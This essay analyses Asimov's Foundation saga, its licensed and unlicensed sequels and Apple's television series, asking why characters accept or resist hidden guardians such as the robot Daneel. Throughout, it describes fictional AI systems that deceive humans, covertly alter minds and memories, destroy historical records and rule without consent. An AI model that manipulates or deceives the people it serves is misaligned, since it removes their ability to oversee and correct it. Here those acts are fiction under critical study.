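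Trevize doesn't estimate how likely an invasion is. Suppose the chance is one per cent in every thousand years. The risk would be only about half of one per cent over the next five centuries, but about 63 per cent over a hundred thousand years. A danger can therefore be negligible for now and still be worth preparing for, which is the best point in Trevize's favour. But there would be no hurry, because humanity could spend another thousand years learning about Gaia and debating whether to join it, with only a one per cent risk of invasion in that time.

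The fact that humans have never met aliens is also hard to interpret. In *Foundation's Edge*, the Gaian elder Dom tells a legend about people outside time who chose a history in which humans had the galaxy to themselves. If the legend is at all true, the lack of aliens in this galaxy is little evidence that other galaxies lack them too.

Trevize made his choice first and looked for a reason afterwards, so he may have settled for an argument that happened to support it. His instinct has often been right, but that doesn't make him equally good at explaining why. At the end of *Foundation's Edge*, he gave a different reason for choosing Galaxia, which was that he could still reverse the decision. If Galaxia is humanity's only defence, reversing it would be a disaster, so the new reason undermines the old one.

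Even if the argument works, it shows only that Galaxia would survive. Trevize doesn't claim people would be happier or better in it. Someone could accept every step and still regard the loss of separate minds as a terrible sacrifice for safety.

### Why the last lines are uneasy

The novel ends with the question of whether Galaxia will be ready in time. Trevize replies that no other intelligence has interfered with humans in all their history, and that this need only continue for a few more centuries. He adds that "it is not as though we had the enemy already here among us." He feels a twinge of trouble as he says this but ignores it, and he doesn't look down at Fallom, who is watching him.

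Fallom makes Trevize uneasy because she is a Solarian. Bander, another Solarian, called ordinary people half-humans and looked forward to their extinction, after which each Solarian could take a planet. Fallom has shown no such wish. On Alpha she played the flute beautifully without touching it, which helped win over the woman who warned the travellers to escape. But if she merges with Daneel, humanity's guardian will be partly Solarian, and Asimov doesn't indicate whether the merged mind would share Bander's outlook.

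Trevize's twinge also matters because the case for Galaxia depends on his instinct. He had a bad feeling about Fallom on Solaria and didn't want to take her along. If his instinct is as good as Gaia and Daneel believe, he should take this warning seriously. If he can safely ignore it, his instinct may also have been less reliable than they believe when he chose Galaxia.

*Forward and Backward with the Foundation* treats Fallom and the aliens as separate threats and suggests that Gaia was not Asimov's final answer to how a galaxy should be run. The 116th edition of the *Encyclopedia Galactica*, which Asimov quotes throughout the series, is published on Terminus about five centuries after Trevize's decision. Publishing a reference book would be odd if everyone shared one mind by then.

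Asimov never wrote the sequel. Wilkins thinks Asimov had left himself no good way to continue the plot, and mentions an unsourced claim that he wanted to make the Solarians the villains of another book. Wimmer suspects that Asimov was tired of the story. Wimmer finds the ending too dark for a series that champions humanity, and would have preferred the travellers to bring Earth back to life.

### How Seldon finds out

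Asimov's next *Foundation* novel, *Prelude to Foundation*, goes back to Seldon's youth. Seldon spends most of the book hiding from the first minister, Demerzel, with Hummin's help. He doesn't know that both men are Daneel. He travels around Trantor looking for a society small enough for a first test of psychohistory, and he keeps hearing old stories about robots, which no longer exist in the Empire.

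The people of Mycogen, a secretive sector, have a sacred book that mentions robots and a lost home world called Aurora. Seldon and Dors Venabili, the historian who protects him, enter the temple in disguise, hoping to question a robot there. They are caught and face execution, but Hummin arrives in time to save them. In another sector, an old woman named Mother Rittah tells Seldon that humanity came from Earth. Her stories include two heroes named Da-Nee and Ba-Lee.

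Seldon discovers who Daneel is after the mayor of the Wye sector tries to overthrow the Emperor. Her coup collapses because Demerzel has already undermined her forces, and Seldon learns that Hummin is Demerzel. He works out the rest from Hummin's strange ability to talk almost anyone, including the rulers of Mycogen, into almost anything. Hummin had persuaded Seldon himself to devote his life to psychohistory when they had only just met. Seldon connects this with the legends of a robot who could pass for a man, and he presses Demerzel until he admits that he is a robot, the Daneel of Mother Rittah's stories.

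Seldon has good reasons to cooperate. He already believes the Empire is dying and wants to do something about it. He has also found a test case in Trantor, whose 800 sectors are varied enough to stand in for the galaxy. Daneel can protect him while he works. Both want psychohistory, Seldon to save civilisation and Daneel to judge what would harm humanity.

Seldon could still have resented the way Daneel recruited him. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* observes that half the dangers in the book are artificial, because Daneel, as Demerzel, was really arranging a grand tour for a promising young academic. Seldon forgives Daneel and keeps his secret. Seldon later deceives the settlers on Terminus in a similar way, with the Encyclopedia. Asimov had written that deception more than forty years earlier, but the prequel makes it look like something Seldon learned from Daneel.

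Seldon's agreement is harder to trust than Trevize's. Daneel needed Trevize to decide freely, but he needed Seldon to do a job, so he had less reason to leave Seldon's mind alone. Seldon can't test whether his mind has been adjusted, and the brain recordings that Darell's group used are centuries in the future. But the Mule found that converting people weakened their drive, and a mathematician without drive would have been little use to Daneel.

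Seldon also begins to suspect that Dors is a robot. He marries her anyway.

### How Daneel survives a public accusation

*Forward the Foundation* begins eight years later. Laskin Joranum, a politician known as Jo-Jo, wants to replace Demerzel as first minister and then take control of the Empire. He speaks well and his movement is growing, and Seldon fears that psychohistory won't survive if Joranum wins.

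Seldon suspects that Joranum was born in Mycogen, where he would have grown up believing in robots. Seldon sends his adopted son, Raych, to Joranum's headquarters, where Raych pretends to be a supporter and tells Joranum that Demerzel is a robot. Joranum accuses Demerzel in public, and the story spreads across Trantor. Demerzel says nothing until everyone is waiting for his answer, then laughs when a reporter asks him whether he is a robot.

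People on Trantor assume that a robot can't laugh, so when Daneel laughs at the accusation, they dismiss it as ridiculous. Joranum becomes a joke and loses his influence. Seldon had coached Daneel beforehand because laughing didn't come naturally to him.

The accusation was true, and Seldon had deliberately supplied it. He revealed the secret through a man whose humiliation would discredit it, which protected Daneel better than silence would have. Anyone who later found real evidence would have to repeat a story that all of Trantor had laughed at. The Second Foundation also used the truth to mislead people when it let the people hunting it catch fifty genuine psychologists.

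Daneel and Seldon expect the public to turn against a robot in high office. Joranum expects it too, or the accusation would be no use to him. As Demerzel, Daneel has served two emperors, but none of them thinks his record would save him. They may be wrong, since the public never gets to judge him knowing the truth. Joranum makes the charge to gain power, and Daneel answers it with a trick. He tells the truth about himself only to a few people in private, when he needs something from them.

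Daneel leaves office soon after the victory, and Seldon succeeds him. Near the end of his life, Seldon also adopts Daneel's methods. His project is short of support, so his granddaughter Wanda, a mentalic, influences people's minds to help it survive. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* criticizes the novel because no character questions the morality of this.

### What if Trevize had refused?

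Joranum's defeat suggests what would have happened if Trevize had gone home and told everyone about Daneel. He would have been an exiled politician describing an ancient robot on the moon of a planet that most people had forgotten. Branno no longer remembered that Gaia existed, and Daneel's robots had removed the records anyone would need to check his story. Trevize might not even have been able to tell it, because Daneel could have erased his memory of the meeting, as Giskard had done to people who learned too much.

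Force would have been even less likely to work. Trevize carried weapons, but Daneel could have changed Trevize's mind before he used them. The First Foundation had a shield that had held off a Speaker of the Second Foundation. A fleet equipped with it might have been a threat, but Trevize would first have had to persuade Terminus to send one.

Trevize could also have tried to keep Fallom. Without her, Daneel would soon have died, leaving Gaia to continue without him. But Fallom wanted to stay, and Bliss, the only traveller with mental powers of her own, had given way.

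Trevize's best chance of stopping Daneel was to withdraw his decision. Daneel had trusted Trevize's judgement when he chose Galaxia, so he could not easily ignore it if Trevize now told him to stop. Daneel might have looked for another judge, but he had little time left. He might also have decided that stopping would harm humanity, in which case the Zeroth Law would have required him to disobey.

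A refusal from Trevize would therefore have tested Daneel's claim that he needed a free human decision. Trevize agrees, so neither he nor the reader learns whether the claim was true.

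## How did later writers and the television series judge Daneel's rule?

In 1995, three years after Asimov's death, the American novelists Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin signed with his estate and HarperCollins to write new *Foundation* novels. They set the books in Seldon's lifetime, five centuries before Trevize, so his decision had to stand, but they could still change what readers know about Daneel, the robot who wanted it.

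In *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, Bear, Benford and Brin (1997) discuss their plans at the Eaton Conference in California in April 1996. The moderator, the pharmacologist Joseph D. Miller, asks why Asimov joined the robots to the Empire. Benford answers that both series are about control, since the Three Laws control robots and the Seldon Plan controls history. Joining the two, he says, let Asimov put the robots in control. Brin thinks Asimov was repairing his own earlier ideas.

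### Brin's four phases

Brin divides the saga into four phases. In each, Asimov finds a new way to steer humanity and then notices what is wrong with it.

| Phase | What steers humanity | What it was meant to repair | The new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statistical laws that govern huge populations | The apparent chaos of history | Chance events push history off course |
| 2 | The Second Foundation | Disturbances such as the Mule | A permanent human ruling class |
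| 3 | Robots acting as disinterested servants | Rule by a human elite | Robots have memory and free will, while humans are ignorant and predictable |
| 4 | Galaxia | Rule by robots | The end of individual life |

Brin compares the robots to the eunuchs who served Chinese emperors. A eunuch has no children, so he can't found a dynasty and has less reason to seize power. The comparison explains why Asimov might have trusted robots more than psychologists, but it doesn't account for Daneel's long life. People restrict hereditary power partly because it outlasts the person who first earned it, and Daneel has stayed in charge for twenty thousand years without needing an heir.

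Brin and Benford also worked out how the robots could have kept the Empire stable without adjusting many minds, by arranging society so that almost everyone would do what the robots wanted without ever meeting one. Benford jokes that he pasted Brin's e-mail about this into his novel. In this scheme, aristocrats compete for rank and believe they are in charge, while an honest and unimaginative civil service runs everything. Talented people compete for academic honours instead and have few children. Artists and eccentrics receive rewards that bring them into the open, where the authorities can isolate them.

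In a later blog post, *The Robots and Foundation Universe*, Brin (2015) presents the phases as an argument Asimov had with himself, decade after decade. The publication dates don't fit this account very well. Asimov mentioned a second foundation before he invented the Mule. Gaia appeared in 1982, four years before Asimov made Daneel responsible for it, so the third and fourth phases developed together.

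A fan review titled *Foundation's Triumph* offers a simpler explanation. Psychohistory made the First Foundation's victories certain, so Asimov needed the Mule to restore suspense. The Second Foundation then defeated the Mule and made victory certain again, so he needed Gaia. Asimov could have had both motives. Brin's phases are still a good account of what is wrong with each kind of guardian, but they are weaker evidence of what Asimov was thinking.

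Brin expected a fifth phase. He believed Asimov would have noticed what Galaxia does to individuals and found a way out, as he had before.

### Did the robots groom Trevize?

Miller accepts that Trevize has a gift for correct decisions. He compares Trevize to the observer in some interpretations of quantum mechanics, whose measurement settles which of several possible states is real. Brin replies that no such gift exists. In his view, Daneel's robots raised Trevize to believe he was always right, so that he would order them to do what they had already decided to do.

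Brin's explanation starts from the Laws of Robotics. The Zeroth Law lets the robots change human society, but the Second Law still makes them want human orders, "like an itch to be scratched". They can satisfy this need by raising a human who will give the right order. Brin thinks they did this with Seldon by making him obsessed with predictability.

Asimov's novels give this theory some support. The only evidence that Trevize's instinct is special comes from his own successes and from Gaia, which wants him to choose. His instinct is also sometimes wrong. He trusts his friend Compor, who has informed on him, and he thinks the Second Foundation alone is keeping the Plan on course, when Gaia is also helping. When he chooses Galaxia, he feels sure that he is right but can't say why, which is consistent with someone having trained him to trust his feelings.

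But no scene shows robots or their agents bringing Trevize up, and Brin quotes no passage in which Asimov denies the gift. Trevize also distrusts his certainty enough to spend all of the next novel looking for a reason, which people who believe they are always right don't usually do. The case of Seldon is weaker still, because in *Prelude to Foundation* he thinks psychohistory has no practical use, and Daneel has to persuade him as an adult to work on it.

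Even if the robots had made Trevize overconfident, they couldn't have known from that alone which future he would choose. He could have picked Branno's empire with complete confidence. He disliked the idea of losing his individuality, which gave the robots some reason to expect him to refuse Galaxia. They would have had to shape his preferences as well as his confidence, and Brin doesn't explain how.

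The theory also works only if Daneel needed nothing more than permission. A groomed man could give him that, but not the independent judgement he seems to want in *Foundation and Earth*.

Brin makes a better point in passing. When Miller says that the future had to be one of the two Foundations or Gaia, Brin answers, "That's what they tell Trevize." By then Trevize distrusted Branno and hated the Second Foundation, so Gaia could influence his decision by choosing which options to offer him, without altering his mind or interfering in his childhood.

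### Robots who reject the Zeroth Law

In Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997), Seldon rises from professor to first minister in about six months. Benford replaces Asimov's comparison of people to gas molecules with a model in which the Empire learns as a whole and contains knowledge that no single member has, much as a market price can reflect facts that no one trader knows. If this model is right, a society might correct some of its own mistakes without a guardian who understands everything.

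The new trilogy also explains why humans never met aliens. Before human settlers arrived, robots reshaped planets for them and exterminated the species already there. This damages Daneel's cause more than anything in Asimov's own novels, because the Zeroth Law protects only humanity and so allows robots to exterminate other species. It also changes Trevize's argument for Galaxia, since he doesn't know that robots killed other species, which may have left humans as the only intelligent one in the galaxy.

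Brin attributes this crime to other groups of robots, not to Daneel's. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* calls this "a bit of a copout", because the same morality justifies what Daneel's side does to human records. At the conference, Brin also said he wanted to use Asimov's story "Blind Alley", in which a human bureaucrat helps an alien race escape to the Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. The survivors would have good reason to hate humans, which would give Trevize's fear of invaders a plausible cause.

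In *An Extended Vacation on Trantor*, Bear writes that Asimov's novels raised questions of predestination and freedom that Asimov never had time to explore. Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) explores these questions through a split among the robots. The Giskardians, including Daneel, follow the Zeroth Law. Their opponents, the Calvinians, accept only the original three laws and are named after Susan Calvin, the robot expert in Asimov's early stories. They believe, as Brin had described in 1996, that humans should govern their own lives and know the truth about their past.

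The Calvinians are the first characters who can challenge Daneel on equal terms, because they know what he is, understand the Laws and don't want his power for themselves. But the First Law forbids them to let a human come to harm through inaction, so they can't leave people alone either. Brin has a small sect propose a more radical answer, that robots should ask humans what they want.

In his review of Bear's novel *Foundation and Chaos*, Silver finds it hard to see Daneel's opponents as anything but subversive because readers have known Daneel for so long. Silver thinks Bear tries to correct for this by keeping Daneel offstage for most of the book.

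### Lodovik Trema and Vara Liso

Lodovik Trema is one of Daneel's trusted robots until a storm of subatomic particles called neutrinos erases the Three Laws from his brain. He then chooses to follow them anyway. Asimov's robots had always behaved well because the Laws compelled them, but Trema shows that a robot might do so by choice, which would make the Laws less necessary than everyone in the saga supposes.

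According to Bear's page for the novel, Daneel responds by having Trema secretly reprogrammed. Trema has done nothing wrong, but Daneel can't be sure of him. Daneel alters Trema's mind when he could have tried to persuade him, much as he does with humans. Silver complains that Bear never fully explores what a robot without laws would be like. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* makes the same complaint and calls for Trema to do something truly threatening with his freedom.

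Vara Liso is a human threat to Seldon's project. She is a powerful mentalic who has deserted the group that will become the Second Foundation, and she tells the authorities about it. Her patron, Farad Sinter, is a courtier who correctly believes that robots meddle in human affairs and wants to use this to gain power at court. Asimov's Joranum made the same accusation for the same reason. In both novels, the reader may hope the accusation fails, even though it is true, because of who is making it.

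Bear also has Seldon publicly renounce psychohistory after he realises that a mentalic tyrant would wreck the Plan. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* criticises this as unconvincing, since Seldon is already creating a Second Foundation to handle the unexpected. It suggests that he should instead despair because other people are taking over his work.

The novel's most troubling change to Daneel comes in the first chapter, where Bear describes an elderly Seldon longing to see him again. Seldon imagines a joyful reunion, followed by complaints about the demands Daneel had placed on him. He can't tell anyone about Daneel or about what his wife Dors really was, because "Daneel had made sure of that." In Asimov's prequel, Seldon appeared to keep the secret out of friendship. In Bear's novel, neither Seldon nor anyone else can tell how much of his loyalty is friendship.

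### How Seldon and Daneel part

Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999) takes place in the last months of Seldon's life. He has finished recording his messages for Terminus and has nothing left to do. It still bothers him that planets sometimes become extraordinarily creative and then collapse in violence. The three authors call this chaos and trace it to an infection that limits human intelligence. People who begin to think too brilliantly fall ill, and their societies collapse.

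The infection gives Daneel a much stronger defence than he had in Asimov's novels. If humans are sick, he is less like a dictator and more like a doctor who keeps a patient quiet until there is a cure. But a doctor normally tells the patient about the disease, and nobody has agreed to the devices that Daneel's robots have placed around the inhabited worlds to calm people's emotions.

Dors makes this objection after Trema gives her the preserved head of Giskard, from which she learns how the Zeroth Law began. In the passage from the novel that Switzer quotes in *Foundation's Triumph*, she still thinks Daneel was right to put humanity above individuals, but she is upset that he and Giskard took this path "without consulting any humans at all." She turns against him. A robot can therefore accept the Zeroth Law and still reject the way Daneel has used it.

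Seldon stays closer to his old friend Daneel. Rebels from a planet undergoing a creative outburst show him ancient ships full of records from humanity's past, and he lets robots destroy the ships. He has good reason to fear chaos, but he is helping Daneel keep people ignorant of their history. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* calls some of his decisions in the novel shocking.

A group of Calvinians then kidnaps Seldon and takes him to Earth. They offer to send him five hundred years into the future, when Daneel reveals Galaxia, so that he can judge it. Seldon would in some ways be a better judge than Trevize, because he has known Daneel for decades and understands psychohistory. But he is also Daneel's friend and may not be able to criticise him freely. Seldon's granddaughter Wanda and Daneel stop the plan, so Trevize will decide instead.

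In their last conversation, Seldon tells Daneel he believes the Second Empire will include Galaxia and both Foundations, rather than Galaxia replacing everything else. If he is right, he says, people will still be publishing new editions of the *Encyclopedia Galactica* in a thousand years, and he offers to bet on it. Asimov's chapter headings quote an edition from about that time, so readers know that Seldon will win.

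The bet cleverly uses Asimov's own text against Galaxia, but it proves less than Brin wants because the encyclopedia doesn't show who governs its readers or whether Daneel is still at work. The fan review is enthusiastic anyway, and imagines healthy, independent humans absorbing Gaia instead of joining it. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* is more sceptical, because Brin never explains how Branno's arrogant First Foundation could become a society capable of this. Publishers Weekly's review of *Foundation's Triumph* calls the novel preachy and boring.

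Brin's novel leaves Daneel in charge for the next five centuries, though some of Daneel's own robots oppose him and his closest human friend bets on a different future. Brin later published a short further ending on his website.

### Kingsbury and the end of secret knowledge

Donald Kingsbury wrote *Psychohistorical Crisis* (2001) without the estate's permission and ignored Asimov's later novels. In his version, the Second Foundation won long ago, and its successors, the Pscholars, rule a peaceful galaxy and keep psychohistory to themselves. There are no mentalics. The Mule's equivalent controlled emotions with a machine, which later engineers turned into the "fam", a small artificial brain that most people carry to extend their memory and intelligence.

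Kingsbury's novel opens with the Pscholars destroying the fam of one of their own, Eron Osa. Walton (2011), in *The Lens of History*, explains that Osa loses most of his mind and memory with it. He can't remember his crime. Daneel and Giskard often made people forget dangerous knowledge, and Asimov usually described this as gentle, but Kingsbury tells the story from the victim's side.

Osa has threatened the Pscholars' monopoly. A review from NESFA, a science fiction society, describes the crisis of the title as an obvious result of Asimov's idea, because sooner or later other people will learn psychohistory and start to predict what the official forecasters will do. Another group, the Oversee, is already trying to reinvent it.

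Asimov's Seldon believed that a forecast fails once people know about it. Osa finds mathematics that include the forecast's own effect. As a simple illustration, suppose the number of cars on a bridge equals 900 minus 0.8 times the number a traffic office announces in advance. If the office announces 900 cars, only 180 come. If it announces 180, 756 come. But if it announces 500, 500 come, so the public forecast is correct.

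A whole society is much harder to predict than a bridge. Brin (2023), in *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox*, quotes a reader who argues that fear of the revolution Marx predicted led some capitalists to accept reforms, which made the revolution less likely. In this reader's account, later generations lost that fear and undid the reforms, so the danger returned. A good public forecast would have to allow for both the fear and the complacency that follows it, as well as for rival forecasters. Several forecasts might each come true if announced, and whoever chose between them would still have power.

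Even so, Kingsbury identifies the weakest part of the guardians' case. If publicity no longer ruins the Plan, their only remaining motive for secrecy is political. In the novel, Osa's mathematics is at first so difficult that only a few people understand it, but half a century later schools teach it to teenagers.

Stoddard (2002), in *Psychohistorical Crisis*, reads the novel as a libertarian answer to Asimov. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* prefers it to every other sequel, including Asimov's own, because it solves the problem of the psychologists without bringing in a stronger guardian. In the novel, robots appear only in a joke about an ancient megalomaniac called Danny-Boy. But the essay doubts that even Osa's improved statistics could predict a galaxy in which one person, such as Seldon or the Mule, can change everything.

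### Demerzel on television

Apple's television series *Foundation*, which began in 2021, gives Daneel's false name, Demerzel, to a female robot played by Laura Birn. Three clones of the emperor Cleon I rule the Empire together: the young Brother Dawn, the middle-aged Brother Day and the elderly Brother Dusk. New clones replace them as they age. Demerzel raises, advises and outlives the clones.

Asimov's Daneel serves emperors as a disguise and can resign when he likes, but Demerzel, his television counterpart, can't. In the second season (2023), the writers reveal that an earlier emperor imprisoned her beneath the palace after a war between humans and robots. Cleon I found her there as a boy. Many years later he released her, but first he altered her programming so that she had to protect him and his line of clones. He left the Empire in her care because he trusted her more than his clones.

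Demerzel therefore has enormous power over the emperors but very little control over her own actions. At the end of the first season she kills the young Brother Dawn because rebels have altered his genes, although Brother Day is inclined to spare him. Afterwards she tears the skin from her face in grief. Unlike Giskard, whose brain failed when he harmed people for a good he couldn't prove, she has to go on working after harming people for a family she didn't choose to serve.

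The emperors have always known that Demerzel is a robot, and they depend on her too much to object, but they don't know how completely she controls them. In the second season, one Brother Dusk and his former lover, Rue, discover what Cleon I did to her and learn that she has been editing the emperors' memories. They are horrified, and neither survives the discovery. Unlike Trevize, they never get to decide what should happen to the robot they have found.

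In the third season (2025), set about a century and a half later, Demerzel chooses to confide in a priestess, Zephyr Vorellis, about the conflict between her duty to humanity and her programmed duty to the Cleons. This conflict is the series' main addition to Asimov's idea. A critic of Daneel can say that nobody is able to check him. Demerzel does have a check, but the man who imposed it designed it to protect his own family, so it makes her more dangerous to everyone else.

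In the season's last episode, a Brother Dusk who is due to be executed ends Demerzel's rule by destroying her and the clones. She had believed she was the last robot, but the final scene shows others on the Moon, where Asimov's Trevize found Daneel. Apple had already renewed the series for a fourth season.

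## Why was the Second Foundation hunted and Daneel accepted?

Both reactions were more complicated than the question suggests. Most citizens of the First Foundation expected the Second Foundation to protect them and took no part in hunting it. During the war with Kalgan this belief was so common that when Toran Darell tells the mayor of Terminus that defeat is impossible, the mayor takes him for one more believer in "the mystical help of the Second Foundation". Jole Turbor, the broadcaster in Darell's group, visits Kalgan near the end of the war and finds morale terrible because people there are also sure that the Second Foundation will eventually step in to help the First.

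In *Second Foundation*, the First Speaker says that the same people on Terminus who hated and envied his society's supposed superiority also relied on it completely. Even Darell, the most determined of the hunters, would have given up the fight for his daughter's sake. Before he tests her for signs of adjustment, she asks what he will do if he finds any. He says that he will do nothing, and that the two of them will go back to Trantor and stop caring about the rest of the galaxy. He would then have been living on the planet where the Second Foundation had its headquarters.

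Trevize also does not fully accept Daneel. Meeting the robot does ease his worries about Galaxia, as Reger writes, because it gives him a reason for his choice. But the worry returns in the novel's last lines, when he avoids looking at Fallom. In Penguin Random House's description of the book, he feels that he chose correctly, but "that is not enough. He must know." By the end he has an argument about invaders from other galaxies, though he still does not know that he was right.

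According to SuperSummary, Daneel was the hidden architect of the Seldon Plan as well as Galaxia. Trevize doesn't hold the Plan against him, though in the previous novel he had wanted to destroy the Second Foundation for guiding people along it.

### Seven encounters compared

The table lists the main cases in Asimov's novels where someone finds a hidden guardian or becomes convinced that there is one. Trevize has two rows because he reacts in opposite ways to different guardians.

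| Who finds out (published) | Guardian | Earlier injury by a mentalic | How they learn | Choice offered | Means of resistance | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darell's group (1949–50) | Second Foundation | The Mule's conquest, about sixty years before | Brain records, then a forced confession | None | Mental Static and a state's resources | Hostile |
| Branno (1982) | Second Foundation | None in living memory | Inference | None | A fleet and a mental shield | Hostile |
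| Gendibal (1982) | Gaia | None he knows of | Mathematics, then Novi's mind | None | His own mentalic powers | Hostile |
| Trevize on Terminus (1982) | Second Foundation | None in living memory | Inference | None | None; he is under arrest | Hostile |
| Trevize on the Moon (1986) | Daneel | None he knows of | A search, then Daneel's own account | He has already chosen Galaxia | One ship and hand weapons | Accepts, with doubts |
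| Seldon (1988) | Daneel | None he knows of | Deduction, then Daneel's admission | Daneel asks for his help | None | Accepts |
| Joranum (1993) | Daneel | None he knows of | A tip that Seldon planted | None | A political movement | Hostile |

Trevize's two rows make the most useful comparison because he is the same man in the same year of the story, he has little power on either occasion, and no mentalic has injured him as far as he knows. The rows differ in who the guardian is, how Trevize hears about it and what part it gives him in the decision.

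### The Mule's legacy

Terminus was able to hunt the Second Foundation largely because of the Mule. After his conquest, its scientists began studying the brain, and everyone there already accepted that one mind could take over another. Darell treats the two threats as one, telling his friends that his device can make any place safe from the Second Foundation "or from any future Mule".

But everyone on Terminus had inherited the same conquest, and most of them concluded instead that the Second Foundation was on their side because it had stopped the Mule. The conquest also can't explain why Branno and Trevize want to be rid of the Second Foundation two centuries later, when the Mule is a distant historical figure.

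Darell's friends see one injury firsthand. Homir Munn, the shy librarian they sent to Kalgan, returns without his stammer and full of confident theories. When his brain record shows that someone has adjusted him, his eyes fill with tears. He says that he feels no different, then decides that his friends are plotting to kill him, and Anthor knocks him out. Seeing this may well have hardened the group, but it can't have started the hunt, because Darell had already built his weapon. Nobody witnesses a similar injury on the Moon, where Daneel assures Trevize that he left Trevize's decision alone.

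A better test would be how someone judges Daneel after discovering that Daneel has altered their mind. None of the seven is known to be in that position. Giskard, who did alter people, usually made them forget.

### A ruling class or a servant

The psychologists of the Second Foundation mean to govern the Second Empire, whereas Daneel doesn't want to govern anything for his own sake. The literary scholar Jari Käkelä writes in a note to *Managing and Manipulating History* (2014) that Daneel is an Asimovian robot and so will never consider himself more important than the humanity he guards. David Brin had the same difference in mind when he compared the robots to trustworthy eunuchs.

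How much this explains depends on the complaint, and Darell and Trevize had different ones. Trevize mainly objected that the Second Foundation would take the reward after other people had done the work. That objection largely doesn't apply to Daneel, a robot with no heirs and no wish for a throne. Darell objected to living out a course that somebody else had chosen. Just after his apparent victory he asks himself, "When can a man know he is not a puppet?" Daneel had been choosing courses for people for twenty thousand years, and his good intentions would have been little comfort to Darell.

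So the difference between rulers and servants explains Trevize's change of attitude better than it explains why the Second Foundation was hunted and Daneel was accepted. If Darell had landed on the Moon instead of Trevize, he would probably have started looking for a weapon to use against Daneel.

Being a robot can also make a guardian less acceptable. Joranum thinks that calling Demerzel a robot will be enough to ruin him, and both Daneel and Seldon take the threat seriously. People in the Empire have no robots and no experience of the Three Laws. A robot's promise to serve reassures only someone who believes the Laws still bind him, and Trevize has only Daneel's word that they do.

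Gendibal is also a difficult case, because he is hostile to the people of Gaia even though they have an equivalent of the Laws of Robotics built into them and are very unlike a normal ruling class. He knows only that someone stronger than the Second Foundation is at work, and he assumes that they want what he would want in their place.

### What the guardian told them and asked of them

Seldon and Trevize investigated, just as Darell's group did. Seldon worked out who Hummin was before Daneel admitted it, and Trevize crossed a large part of the galaxy looking for Earth. The difference is in how the searches ended. Daneel wanted Trevize to find him, partly because, according to Fandom's summary, he was dying. Once the ship was inside the Moon, he gave his name and told his story.

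Pelleas Anthor gives Darell's group an explanation only after Darell turns the Mental Static up to maximum and Anthor rolls on the floor screaming. Even then, the most important parts of his account are lies. The real Second Foundation never truthfully explains its purposes to the people of Terminus.

It makes sense that this would matter. A woman who finds a tracking device under her car will assume that someone is stalking her. If her brother tells her that he put it there because thieves stole her last car, she may be furious with him, but she no longer has to guess who did it or why. She still has to decide whether he is telling the truth.

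The Second Foundation's history partly fits this. It had shown itself openly once, to stop the Mule, and most people responded by trusting it. It made enemies of Kleise and Darell by secretly altering the minds of officials and scholars. But this is weak evidence, because the Second Foundation had revealed its existence and power but not its intention to rule.

The Second Foundation could not easily have said more, because explaining the Plan to the public would have ruined its calculations. Daneel needed only Trevize's agreement, and he could explain himself to Trevize without telling anyone else. He was more candid than the psychologists because he had much less to lose by it, not because he had better manners.

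Asking Trevize to choose also gave him a stake in the answer. By the time he met Daneel, he had already decided for Galaxia and spent a voyage trying to justify it. He could not turn against Daneel without condemning his own decision. Darell had no such stake, because the Second Foundation offered him no part in choosing the future. Anthor, who seemed to be his ally, was there to make sure he reached the wrong conclusion.

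Trevize's companions make the importance of choice less certain. Pelorat had no vote on Galaxia but was still fascinated by Daneel. Bliss had no real say over Fallom and tearfully gave in. Neither is very independent, since Bliss is part of Gaia and Pelorat is in love with her, but they show that people in these novels can go along with a guardian without having chosen anything.

### Did a weapon make the difference?

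Darell can call his work war research, which gives him all the resources of the First Foundation. By the time the group meets again, Mental Static surrounds the mayor's offices, the legislature and most of the important factories. Turbor, stunned, concludes that the struggle is over.

Darell disagrees. He says a perfect defence only keeps them where they are, and they can't stand forever with their fists doubled, looking in every direction for an enemy they can't see. He wants to know whom to defeat. The First Foundation could apparently have shielded its institutions and left the psychologists alone, but the weapon makes Darell more ambitious.

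The weapon didn't make him hostile, since he had worked against the Second Foundation for years without one. Trevize was just as hostile under arrest on Terminus, when he could only say that he would destroy the psychologists if he knew how. Power seems to determine whether people's resentment turns into a hunt more than whether they feel it.

Trevize's and Seldon's acceptance of Daneel is harder to interpret because neither could have stopped him by force. They may have agreed sincerely, or they may have persuaded themselves that they agreed because the alternative was humiliating. Readers can't tell which from the novels, because no character both has a weapon that would work on Daneel and gives his case a fair hearing.

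### What seven cases can settle

Earlier injury doesn't explain the hostility well, since four of the five hostile cases happen without it. The lack of a weapon is a slightly better explanation, but Trevize was helpless on Terminus and still hostile. A robot guardian appears in both cases of acceptance, but also in Joranum's case, so its presence doesn't explain acceptance by itself.

In both cases of acceptance, the guardian gave his own account of himself and asked the person to take part. He did neither in the five hostile cases. Because these two features always occur together, the cases don't show which of them mattered. Separating them would require a guardian who explained everything and asked for nothing, or one who offered a choice while keeping his identity secret. Gaia came close to the second when it asked Trevize to choose without mentioning Daneel, but it did explain itself.

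A third feature that matches just as well is that all five hostile parties want, for themselves or their own people, something the guardian controls. Branno and Gendibal each expect their own side to lead the Second Empire, Joranum wants Demerzel's job, and Trevize on Terminus wants his descendants to enjoy what the First Foundation has built. Darell wants people to be their own masters, but once he believes he has won, he also thinks with satisfaction that the First Foundation is "absolute master of the Galaxy". Turbor, one of his group, asks whether they could learn to use the mentalic sense themselves. Seldon and the later Trevize, who accept Daneel, are not competing with him for anything.

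With so few cases, an exact match is not very impressive. There are 21 ways to pick two rows out of seven, so a feature assigned to two rows at random would have a 1 in 21 chance of matching the two acceptances. Someone who tried six such features would have about a 1 in 4 chance of finding at least one exact match by luck. The seven cases are also not independent observations of how people behave, because one novelist invented them all.

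### Byerley and Calvin

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is another case, closer to a controlled experiment. Four regional governments divide an Earth of 3.3 billion people, and each relies on a huge calculating Machine to run its economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small failures that ought to be impossible. World Steel has overproduced, the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, and the mercury mines at Almaden are in trouble.

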